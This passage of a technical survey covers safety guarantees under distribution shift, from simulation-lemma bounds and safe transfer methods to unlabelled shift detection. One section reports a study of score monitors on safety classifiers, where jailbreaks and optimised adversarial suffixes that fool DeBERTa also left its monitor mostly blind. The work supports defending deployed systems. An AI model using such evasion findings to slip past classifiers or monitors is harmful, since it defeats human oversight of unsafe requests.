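or 9.0 with the same numbers. No better bound is possible, because they construct a pair of environments that reaches it. Translated into costs, their example has a harmless state that costs nothing and a harmful one that costs 1 per step. In the source an agent that starts in the harmless state stays there for ever. In the target it slips into the harmful state with probability 0.001 at each step and never gets out.

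So a policy with an expected cost of exactly zero in the source, which satisfies even a hard constraint, can have an expected cost of 9.0 in the target. A short trial would probably miss this, because about 90 per cent of 100-step trial runs in the target would contain no slip.

### Violations over a fixed number of steps

Operators often care about whether an agent breaks its constraint at all during a task of *T* steps. Imagine running source and target side by side from the same start, with their random outcomes matched as often as possible. At each step the two runs stay together with probability at least 1−δ, so they are still together at the end with probability at least (1−δ)ᵀ. While they are together, a violation in one is a violation in the other. Hence

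$$\text{violation rate in target}\le\text{violation rate in source}+1-(1-\delta)^T .$$

For δ = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, the violation rate can rise by about 63 percentage points. Adding up the mismatches gives a bound of *T*δ = 1, or 100 percentage points, which no increase could exceed.

| Mismatch per step, δ | Rise in cost, usual formula | Rise in cost, exact worst case | Rise in violation rate over 1,000 steps |
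|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 1.0 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9.5 points |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 63 points |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 | nearly 100 points |

The costs in the table use γ = 0.99 and *C* = 1, so no policy can cost more than 100.

To keep the rise in the violation rate below 0.1 percentage points over 1,000 steps, δ must be about one in a million. Even if an observer could spot every abnormal transition, showing with 95 per cent confidence that δ is this small would take about three million target steps with no abnormal transitions, and operators who can safely collect that many steps have little need for the lemma.

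### When the worst case is far off

These figures are for the worst environments that fit the assumptions. In many real environments the rise is much smaller, and the proof shows where the bound is loose.

The bound can be loose when an agent can recover from a harmful state. In the example the agent can never leave that state, whereas a robot that brushes past someone can go back to its lane. The derivation uses *C*/(1−γ), the largest possible difference between the highest and lowest values of *V*ₛ, but the actual difference is enough. If landing in the worst state rather than the best adds only 5 to the agent's expected cost in the source, the rise is at most γ × 0.001 × 5/(1−γ), or about 0.5 instead of 9.9. Operators can estimate this difference in a simulator if it gives sensible costs for states the policy never visited in training.

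The lemma also uses the largest mismatch anywhere, including in places the policy never goes. A new slope behind the warehouse can raise δ even though it is harmless to a robot that works indoors. For the usual starting states, the same formula holds if δ is replaced by the average mismatch, weighted by how often the policy meets each state and action in the source, with later visits discounted. For this reason, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, recommend that a simulator be accurate mainly in the region that relevant policies reach.

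They also explain why one shouldn't rely on this slack when an agent has trained in the simulator. Training searches for policies that score highly, so it can find a dangerous shortcut that the simulator wrongly treats as safe. Even if the simulator is right about 99 per cent of transitions, the agent can learn to repeatedly use a single one that is wrong, and an average over randomly chosen transitions would hide the problem. To fix this, they look for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong and correct the simulator there, which in their experiments reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

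Total variation also counts differences that do no harm. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next observation badly but can give the right value for every policy. Total variation also ignores how far apart outcomes are. If a robot's motion is nearly deterministic and it now stops one centimetre farther along, the old and new outcomes do not overlap, so the total variation is 1 and the lemma gives no useful bound.

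As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, avoid this by measuring the shift with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the robot that is one centimetre. Their version of the lemma, for a single simulator, is

$$\text{cost in target}\le\text{cost in simulation}+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average Wasserstein distance},$$

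where the average is over the states and actions that the policy meets in simulation, and *L*_C limits how quickly expected future cost in the target changes from one state to a nearby one. If a metre makes a difference of at most 2 to expected cost, a centimetre at every step adds at most 1.98 when γ = 0.99. But *L*_C can be very large where harm begins abruptly, as it does at the edge of a loading dock.

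None of this gives a guarantee unless the mismatch is known, and measuring it requires data from the target. Each of the three methods below replaces that measurement with a different assumption.

### Training under disturbed actions

An agent that stays within its cost budget under any dynamics it could meet needs no margin for a rise in cost. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) pursue this in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* by disturbing the agent's actions during training. They build on an earlier method in which one agent, the guide, practises safety in a source task that has no reward, then helps train a second agent, the student, in the target task.

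Their theorem has three assumptions:

- Source and target offer the same actions.
- A mapping turns each target state into a source state without losing anything relevant to safety. If it merges two target states, those two must have the same expected cost for every action and every policy.
- The possible target dynamics form a bounded set.

If the source budget is also no larger than the target budget, then there is a number δ such that any policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the source dynamics is safe under all the possible target dynamics. This holds when δ is the distance from the source dynamics to the furthest of the possible target dynamics, after the mapping, because all of them then lie within δ of the source, where the policy is safe by assumption.

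The result is correct, but the user must still find both δ and a policy that is safe throughout that range. For the warehouse robot, this means knowing how slippery the floor could get and showing that the robot keeps its distance on all such floors. The theorem does not guarantee that such a policy exists, and if δ is large, the only safe policy may be to stand still.

If δ is underestimated, the guarantee no longer holds, but the excess cost is still bounded. Suppose the target dynamics lie 0.001 beyond δ in total variation. Some mixture of the source and target dynamics then lies inside the tested range and within 0.001 of the target, so the simulation lemma applies to the remaining gap. With γ = 0.99 and *C* = 1, the policy's cost can exceed its budget by at most 9.9.

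In practice, Zubia and colleagues control the disturbance size α, not δ. A larger α should make a policy safe over a wider range of dynamics, but a formula linking the two exists only in special cases. They therefore tested guides directly, in simulations of a small wheeled robot that has to avoid obstacles. They varied the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their original values, with eight settings of each, and recorded the average cost at each of the 64 combinations.

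| Guide | One hazard (budget 5) | Five hazards (budget 8) | Eight hazards, eight vases (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| Random noise, α = 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| Random noise, α = 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| Random noise, α = 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |

The table shows each guide's cost under the worst combination of mass and friction. In the task with one hazard, two levels of random noise cut that cost from about 800 to within the budget. In the other two tasks, no guide stayed within budget, whether Zubia and colleagues trained it with random noise, an adversary that chose the disturbances, or a bonus for varied actions. In the five-hazard task, the best guide in the table reduced the worst cost by almost nine-tenths, but the cost was still more than eleven times the budget.

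More noise did not reliably help either. In the simplest task, α = 0.12 did worse than no noise, and α = 0.29 did worse than no noise in the hardest. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained too few guides to say which noise level is best. The results do show that one can't infer a guide's safe range from its training settings. Someone has to test it, and a test on 64 combinations covers only mass and friction.

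A safe guide also does not guarantee a safe student. The theorem covers a guide acting alone, but during training the student acts until it incurs a first cost, and then the guide takes over. The α = 0.29 guide from the simplest task was within budget everywhere, yet in the first round of training under the worst dynamics, one type of student using it had nearly three times the excess cost of a student learning from scratch. In the five-hazard task, however, another student with an α = 0.29 guide started with almost no excess cost under heavy mass and low friction.

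### Training on a simplified model

Engineers sometimes know exactly what a simulator leaves out. A quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, accelerates sideways by tilting. Simulating the tilting motion in full slows training, so engineers may let the policy choose a tilt directly and assume the aircraft reaches it instantly. On the real aircraft, a conventional controller has to produce the tilt the policy commands, and it always lags a little.

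Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, bound the effect of the lag. In a cascade system the inner state, here the tilt, influences the outer state, here position and velocity, but the outer state doesn't influence the inner one. They assume this structure and five further conditions:

- For any given tilt, the simplified model and the real system move the aircraft in the same way.
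- The controller keeps up. Its expected tracking error *e*, the gap between commanded and actual tilt, shrinks by a factor α < 1 at each step, apart from an addition of at most β times the change in the command.
- Over the whole task the commands change by no more than *D* in total, on average.
- Both systems start from the same distribution of outer states.
- A tracking error of size *x* changes the distribution of the next outer state by at most *Lx* in total variation.

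Training limits the expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified model to η. The probability of at least one unsafe step is then no more than η. On the full system, Rabiei and colleagues prove that

$$\text{probability of staying safe}\ \ge\ 1-\eta-\frac{L\,(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha},$$

where *e*₀ is the initial tracking error. The proof adds up the mismatches over the task, with each no larger than *L* times the tracking error at that step. In the simulation lemma the mismatch can be δ at every step for ever. Here each error fades geometrically, so one change of command contributes a limited amount however long the task lasts. If the policy keeps changing its commands, though, *D* grows with the length of the task and the guarantee weakens.

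Engineers can use the extra term to work out how much stricter the limit should be in training. With made-up values of *L* = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.5, *D* = 0.2 and no initial error, the term is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.02. A policy allowed to violate its constraint in at most 5 per cent of tasks should therefore be trained with a limit of 3 per cent. If a heavy payload makes the controller sluggish and α is really 0.9, the term becomes 0.1. The violation rate could then reach 13 per cent, and no training limit would have been strict enough to guarantee a rate of 5 per cent. Rabiei and colleagues propose tightening the limit in this way but did not test it.

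In a simulated test of how the controller's quality affects safety, a quadrotor had to fly to a goal on the very edge of the permitted region. The test covered controllers with natural frequencies (a measure of how fast the controller responds) from 2 to 12 radians per second and damping ratios from 0.2 to 1, with 100 starting conditions for each. Violations occurred only when the frequency was 5 radians per second or less and the damping ratio was 0.6 or less, which is also where tracking was worst. Every other controller had no violations in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The results therefore support the link between tracking and safety but don't establish a low violation rate.

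The experiment also doesn't check the size of the bound. The simulated equations of motion contain no random noise, so any error in tilt, however small, is certain to change the next state. The total variation is then 1 and, strictly, no finite *L* exists. A real aircraft in gusty air is closer to the theorem's assumptions than the simulated one is.

To use the theorem, engineers need *L*, α, β, *e*₀ and *D* for the full system. They can measure α, β and *e*₀ on a test bench, without flying the policy. *D* is harder to measure because the policy chooses its commands in response to what the aircraft does, so the simplified model may give too low a value for *D*. Rabiei and colleagues found it difficult to isolate the effect of changing commands.

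A wrong value for the tracking error leaves a trace, because the controller can log the error. The wet warehouse floor breaks a different assumption, that the same wheel speed moves the robot the same way in both environments. Here the wheel speed is the inner state and the robot's position is the outer state. On the wet floor, the wheels stop exactly when the policy commands, but the robot slides into the person. The tracking error is zero throughout, so an operator who monitors only tracking would not see the failure.

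### Falling back on a cautious policy while learning

Both of those methods freeze the policy before it reaches the target. In SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, the agent keeps learning in the target, with a cautious policy prior as a fallback.

The agent learns a model of the dynamics that gives, for each state and action, a prediction and a margin of uncertainty around it. Before each step, the learning policy proposes an action. The algorithm adds the discounted cost incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, on the assumption that the agent takes the proposed action and then hands over to the prior:

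$$\text{cost so far}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

If the sum is below the budget *d*, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the prior takes over for the rest of the episode. The estimate *Q* is pessimistic because it adds a penalty to each predicted step in proportion to the model's uncertainty at that step. The penalty contains the factor γ/(1−γ) because an error in one prediction affects the cost of every later step, as in the simulation lemma.

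For example, suppose costs are not discounted and the budget is 10. The agent has incurred a cost of 6, and taking its proposed action and then following the prior is estimated to add 3. The total of 9 is within budget, so the agent acts and incurs a cost of 1, which brings its total to 7. Its next proposal has an estimate of 4, which would bring the total to 11, so the prior takes over instead. If the prior adds at most 2 from there, the episode ends at no more than 9.

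The safety proof follows the same pattern. Whenever the agent takes its own action, the check has already shown that handing over to the prior afterwards would keep the expected total within budget. If the next proposal fails the check, the agent can therefore hand over to the prior and stay within that budget in expectation. The first step has no earlier check, so the proof assumes that the prior is safe from the start. Under that assumption, with probability at least 1−δ (here δ is a chosen failure probability, not a mismatch), the expected cost of every learning episode stays within the budget. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) prove a related bound for a run-time shield. That bound also depends on the errors of a learned model and cost estimate.

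Users of SOOPER must know in advance that the prior meets the constraint in the target. The theorem also requires the model's margins to contain the true dynamics. This assumes Gaussian noise and known limits on how complicated and how steep the dynamics can be. If the margins are too narrow, the handover comes too late. Data from the target can correct the model's predictions over time, an advantage over a frozen filter, but the early episodes have to be safe before those data exist.

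If the prior is unsafe in the target, the algorithm has nothing to fall back on. For example, a prior that makes the warehouse robot brake 1.4 metres from a person is safe on the wet floor, where the robot stops in about 1.02 metres, but not on spilled oil with μ = 0.1, where it needs about 2.04 metres. On the oil, an algorithm with a correct model would reject every proposal to go near a person at speed and hand control to the prior, which would brake too late to keep the robot from hitting them.

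The assumption seems to have mostly held in experiments. Wendl and colleagues transferred policies between simulators with different dynamics in five tasks, and SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning in all of them. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within its cost limit and ended with roughly twice the prior's reward. The constraint also held in simulation when they added action noise that was absent from the priors' training. They attribute this to sufficiently conservative priors, so the result depends on a safety margin that a less cautious prior would not have had.

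The priors for the simulated transfers came from SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, whose experiments show how hard it is to produce a safe prior. Policies are often prepared for the real world by domain randomisation, which means training in many simulators with different physical parameters and limiting the average cost across them. As and colleagues found that policies trained this way for a race car and a four-legged robot met the constraint in simulation but clearly broke it on the real machines. SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ, which steers the policy away from situations that depend on the uncertain parameters. Its policies met the constraint on both machines, in five trials with the car and ten with the robot. These trials measured average cost, and there were too few of them to learn much about rare harms.

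SPiDR's guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch. As and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate this effect without data from the real system, so they use how much the simulators' predictions differ as a substitute. They expect this to work best when the real environment is close to the simulated ones, but it can also work when the gap is larger. In a simulated racing task, SPiDR was the only method tested that met the constraint, even though all the training simulators left out the interaction between tyres and ground. But if all the simulators model a dry floor, their predictions of where a robot will stop can be nearly identical. The penalty is then close to zero, even if the real floor is wet and the predictions are wrong.

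## Detecting a shift without labels

If nobody has measured the mismatch between source and target, operators can only deploy the system and monitor it. They usually have a stream of unlabelled inputs, the model's outputs and some records from the source. They may want to use these to detect three changes, each of which can happen without the others: a shift in the inputs, a drop in the model's accuracy, and a rise in the violation rate.

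Suppose a guard model misses one harmful request in ten. If harmful requests rise from 1 to 5 per cent of traffic, the ones it misses rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of traffic, even though it still catches nine in ten. If the same model moves to a service where people mostly ask about code, its inputs change a great deal, but its accuracy may not change at all. In the reversed-label example, every answer becomes wrong although the inputs stay the same.

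Without labels, we can test only for a shift in the inputs. Any conclusion about accuracy or violations needs a further assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs.

### Comparing scores and embeddings

Much of this work goes back to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which started from the observation that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently when their inputs change. The study altered several datasets in different ways and to different degrees, then compared methods for detecting the changes. The best method ran the inputs through an already trained classifier, which reduces each input to a few numbers, and used a two-sample test to estimate whether the numbers from the old and new inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. Discriminators trained to tell old inputs from new ones helped identify what had changed and whether the change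 was harmful. Later researchers have built more sensitive tests, run them continuously on live traffic, and looked for monitors that raise an alarm only when accuracy falls.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of single numbers, such as the scores from 0 to 1 that a guard model gives to requests. The operator saves a reference set of scores from a period when the model worked well and keeps a window of the most recent ones. For any value *x*, let *F*_ref(*x*) be the share of reference scores at or below *x*, and *F*_w(*x*) the same share in the window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

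$$D=\sup_x\big|F_w(x)-F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big| .$$

If 90 per cent of the reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 65 per cent of the recent ones are, and no other value gives a wider gap, then *D* = 0.25. With 100 scores in each set, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.19 only 5 per cent of the time, so a single test at the 5 per cent level would raise an alarm.

The KS test cannot detect a shift that does not change the distribution of scores. At the second warehouse, the robot's detector gives a person without a vest the same low score as an empty aisle. About one frame in a thousand shows such a person, so the share of frames with a high score falls from 2 to 1.9 per cent and *D* is 0.001. Distinguishing this difference from chance would take about 3.7 million independent frames from each site. Even then, the result would look the same as if slightly fewer people had been in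 the aisles.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test can use more information because it works on embeddings, the long lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs internally. Let *u*₁, …, *u*ₘ be recent embeddings and *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ reference embeddings. The usual estimate is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(u_i,u_j)}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(v_i,v_j)}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k(u_i,v_j)}{mn},$$

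$$\text{where}\quad k(u,v)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The kernel *k* measures the similarity of two embeddings, from 1 when they are identical to nearly 0 when they are far apart compared with σ. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity across the sets. If the averages are 0.6 within each set and 0.5 across them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. When both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. To set an alarm threshold, one can split reference embeddings at random many times, compute the statistic for each split, and take a high percentile of the results.

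Given unlimited data, the MMD test detects any difference between two distributions of embeddings, but with limited data it has trouble detecting rare changes. If a share *q* of the new inputs is of a new kind and the rest are as before, the true MMD² is *q*² times what it would be if all of them were of that kind, or 1/400 as large when *q* is one in twenty. Halving *q* roughly quadruples the sample that either test needs. The MMD test also depends on what the network has learned to represent. A network trained to detect orange may give a person in ordinary clothes nearly the same embedding as an empty aisle.

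### A score monitor on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran a KS monitor on the scores of four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The other two, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are much smaller. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 of another kind:

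- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in a mixture of languages
- harmful passages inside long, harmless text
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier

The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. A monitor that tests at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold than a single test does. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest *D* in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

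The monitor detected the change in 86.8 per cent of 800 runs. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of harmless prompts set off no alarm. With the shorter window, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. Every run eventually produced an alarm, so the other 13.2 per cent involved false alarms rather than missed changes.

The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. The monitors needed about 28 to 35 prompts to detect paraphrases with the small classifiers and 70 to 86 with the large ones. DeBERTa's monitor took longer to detect the optimised suffixes than any other shift, while Llama Guard's detected them faster than any other. Results for one classifier therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

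The experiment measured a constructed change in scores, not lost accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the later ones mostly harmful, so a classifier that labelled every prompt correctly would also have set off the alarm. The test software cut each prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long prompts. The monitor still raised the alarm, based on the harmless text that remained.

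A monitor that tracks a classifier's scores can fail when the classifier does, because prompts that fool the classifier completely get the same low scores as harmless ones. Leong ran a small test of this with 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores detected the change in 2 of 40 runs. The same suffixes raised Llama Guard's scores, and the monitor on those scores detected the change in 14 of 40 runs.

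In the main runs, every prompt after the change was of the new kind, but real shifts usually affect only part of the traffic. In a simulation with a constant share of new prompts, the KS monitor detected the change at least 80 per cent of the time only once that share reached a fifth. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small deviations, reached the same detection rate with a share of 4 per cent, but took about 930 prompts.

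False alarms were tolerable when the harmless prompts resembled those used to set the threshold, with rates from 2.0 per cent for Text-Moderation to 9.5 per cent for DeBERTa. Leong then built a more realistic stream of harmless traffic for DeBERTa from general prompts, assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn exchanges, and the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Setting the threshold on representative traffic should help, but operators would need to know in advance what normal traffic will look like.

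Leong also tried to recalibrate the classifiers after an alarm, using conformal prediction. This method outputs a set of labels designed to include the correct one at a fixed rate, here 90 per cent. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. To adjust for a shift, the method weights old labelled examples by importance weights, estimated with a discriminator trained to tell old embeddings from new ones.

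For three of the four classifiers, the discriminator separated old examples from new traffic perfectly, so every old example received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the recalibration had almost no effect. There was no error message, and the effective sample size was the full 300, which would normally be a good sign. After the switch to paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's label sets contained the correct label about 19 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent.

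Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights improved the rate on the public jailbreaks from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard and from 69.0 to 89.5 per cent for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again. Leong did not test compression on the other shifts. The problem was also harder than covariate shift, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful.

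Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause of a shift, and the cause matters when estimating accuracy from unlabelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because a faulty database join replaces their activity with zeros, in which case the drop is not evidence about whether they will leave.

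One method used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1. When behaviour had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When half the records had lost their activity data, it was off by 0.16, worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. Another method, designed for recording faults, was off by 0.05 for the lost data and 0.41 for the change in behaviour.

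### Searching for a model that disagrees

Another approach is to use a disagreement monitor, which searches for a model that fits the source data about as well as the deployed one but answers differently on new inputs. The source labels don't determine which model is right on those inputs. For example, a vest detector and a person detector give the same answer for every image from the first warehouse, but they disagree about people without vests. Searching for a model that disagrees improves on using a fixed group of models, which may all share the same mistake.

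Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a monitor of this kind called Detectron. It trains the alternatives afresh on each batch of new inputs and so needs the training data at hand. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid this with D3M, which works in three steps:

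1. Train a network whose last layer has a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed ones. The deployed model uses the average prediction.
2. Draw many batches of held-out source inputs. For each batch, sample many alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the deployed model.
3. Do the same with each batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if the highest disagreement exceeds the (1 − α) quantile of the source values. With α = 0.1, that is the 90th percentile.

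The theory covers an idealised version that can search every classifier in the class H whose source error is at most ε_f, the error of the deployed classifier *f*. Call this set H_p. The highest disagreement that any of its members can reach is

$$\epsilon_p=\max_{h\in\mathcal H_p}\Pr_{\text{source}}[h(x)\ne f(x)],\qquad \epsilon_q=\max_{h\in\mathcal H_p}\Pr_{\text{target}}[h(x)\ne f(x)] .$$

If no classifier in H_p disagrees with *f* more in the target than in the source, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training examples grows. If ε_q exceeds ε_p, the monitor detects the shift with high probability once it has enough target inputs. The number it needs is proportional to

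$$\frac{d_p+\log(1/\beta)}{(\xi-2\epsilon_f)^2},$$

where *d*_p is the VC dimension of H_p, β is the accepted chance of a miss, and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement that any single classifier in H_p shows. For the missing vests, ξ is about 0.05 and ε_f is 0.001. With *d*_p = 10, and leaving out β and constant factors, the monitor would need about 4,300 encounters, or three weeks of operation.

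The formula gives no guarantee when ξ is below 2ε_f, as it would be if only one encounter in a thousand were of the new kind. The guarantee can also fail when one alternative already disagrees with *f* often in the source, because the resulting high normal range hides a smaller rise in disagreement by another alternative. In that case, the detection rate is of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however much data the monitor collects.

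The proofs assume two possible labels and one correct labelling rule that belongs to H and holds in both environments. If the deployed model is less accurate in the target than in the source, there is always an alternative to find, because the correct rule fits the source perfectly and disagrees with the model more often in the target.

A rise in disagreement does not imply lost accuracy, because the alternative model may be the one that is wrong. The paper gives a condition under which it would, but no real shift can meet it. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the environments, and no event's probability can change by more than that distance. An alarm therefore indicates that the source data leave some answers open, not that the deployed model has them wrong. In a very flexible class, such as large neural networks, some alternative will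 differ on almost any new input. Most shifts then count as harmful by this definition, so the false-alarm guarantee covers few shifts.

The working version of D3M also differs from the ideal one. It varies only the last layer, so the sampled models mostly agreed with the deployed model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore flattened or sharpened the sampled probabilities with an adjustable temperature and drew labels from them at random. As a result, the monitor depends heavily on the model's confidence. If the robot's detector is 99 per cent confident that an aisle is empty, nearly all the sampled labels will be "empty".

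They tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of a standard set of small photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and microscope slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals. The table shows how often each monitor detected the shift from a batch of 50 inputs, with α set to 0.1.

| Monitor | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph nodes |
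|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on classifier outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the photographs, both two-sample tests did about as well as an alarm that goes off at random in 10% of batches, even though the model was making more mistakes. The disagreement monitors did far better, but D3M was less consistent than Detectron. D3M's detection rate for heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

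In hospital records, a model trained on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days performed almost as well in later years, and here too D3M correctly raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 lost accuracy when other age groups were mixed in, and every monitor in the comparison detected the larger shifts.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, extended this approach to prior-fitted networks, which are foundation models for tables, trained on millions of synthetic datasets. Given a new table of labelled examples, these networks classify further rows without retraining. The paper's monitor, CALD, briefly trains the last part of the network to stay correct on the anchor, a small labelled set from the source, while contradicting its original answers on a batch of new inputs.

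If the new inputs resemble the anchor, the two goals conflict, and the loss on the anchor stays high. If they differ from it, the network can give contradictory outputs for them while still fitting the anchor, and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the final anchor loss is lower than in nearly all the trial runs on source data.

The paper also derives which shifts do harm. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the importance weight of an input together with its label, and let ℓ be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. If everything in the target also occurs in the source,

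$$\text{target error}-\text{source error}=\mathbb E_{\text{source}}\big[(w(x,y)-1)\,\ell(x,y)\big].$$

Only the cases a model gets wrong contribute to its average error, so a shift is harmful only if it makes those cases more common. Two shifts with the same total variation can therefore have opposite effects. A monitor of features responds to changes anywhere in their distribution, so it cannot perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones.

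A shift in census income data increased accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. An MMD monitor still raised an alarm on every batch, while CALD raised none.

The researchers tested 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points, which happened in seven of them. They ran CALD on two networks, TabPFN and TabICL. With the better network for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99 per cent of harmful batches in six of these seven datasets and 71 per cent in the other. But choosing the better network afterwards overstates CALD's performance. With TabPFN alone, it detected only 19 per cent of harmful batches for the lymph-node slides and 46 per cent for a set of bird photographs.

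On four of the seven harmless shifts, the better version raised no alarm at least 92 per cent of the time. But both versions raised alarms on at least 98 per cent of batches from a bank-marketing dataset and at least 92 per cent from a hospital-readmissions dataset. CALD has a proven limit on false alarms, about 7 per cent with the settings used, but only for batches with no shift at all. The researchers also tuned the learning rate on shifted data, which the proof does not allow. A fixed learning rate performed about as well on average.

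The cut-off for harm suits ordinary prediction better than safety. The missing vests raise the robot's error rate by only about two percentage points, so the shift counts as harmless, even though the robot commits twenty times as many violations.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a second signal, the fall in the model's confidence between the anchor and the new inputs, which approximates the loss of accuracy if confidence remains well calibrated. They plot it against the anchor-loss signal and label the region where confidence falls but the anchor loss looks normal "silent harm". They consider such cases possible but rare, based on a link between unusual inputs and uncertain predictions that others have proved only for networks with a single attention layer. The combined detector raises an alarm only when both signals are high, so it would miss these cases.

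A harmful shift may not show up in either signal if the model is wrong but as confident as before. The paper lists concept shift as undetectable without target labels.

### Classifiers that may refuse

A classifier could decline to answer individual inputs whose labels its training does not determine, whereas a monitor warns about a whole batch. The impossibility theorems described earlier assume that a learner must answer every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and obtains a guarantee for any two input distributions, however far apart.

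In their model, called PQ learning, P is the source distribution and Q the target distribution. The learner receives *n* labelled inputs from P and *n* unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier *h* and a set *S* of inputs on which it will answer. A PQ learner for a class H must ensure that, for every P and Q and every true labelling rule *f* in H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\,x\in S\ \text{and}\ h(x)\ne f(x)\,]\le\epsilon
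\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\Pr_{x\sim P}[\,x\notin S\,]\le\epsilon .$$

So it rarely gives a wrong answer in the target and rarely refuses in the source. Their algorithm, Rejectron, achieves this by searching for disagreement, and Ginsberg and colleagues took it as the starting point for Detectron:

1. Choose a classifier *h* that fits all the source labels, and let *S* contain every input.
2. Search H for a classifier that agrees with *h* on all the source examples and disagrees with it on as many target examples in *S* as possible.
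3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the target examples, remove from *S* every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The true rule *f* agrees with *h* on every source example, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. When the search stops, no candidate disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the remaining target examples. This includes *f*, so *h* is wrong on at most that share. Step 3 never removes a source example, so the learner will seldom refuse new inputs from the source. Standard sampling arguments extend both conclusions to inputs outside the samples.

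This solves the site where nobody wears a vest, which was impossible without refusal. The algorithm detects that the rules "person" and "orange" give different answers there, so it returns a refusal instead of a prediction.

The robot can refuse often after a shift, because the guarantee limits refusals only on source data. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that most other definitions also require few refusals on test data. At the site where one person in twenty wears no vest, the robot would refuse about 10 of its 200 daily encounters and avoid the four violations they would otherwise cause. Where nobody wears one, it would refuse all 200. Each refusal also needs a safe fallback. A warehouse robot can stop and call someone, but a car on a motorway has fewer options.

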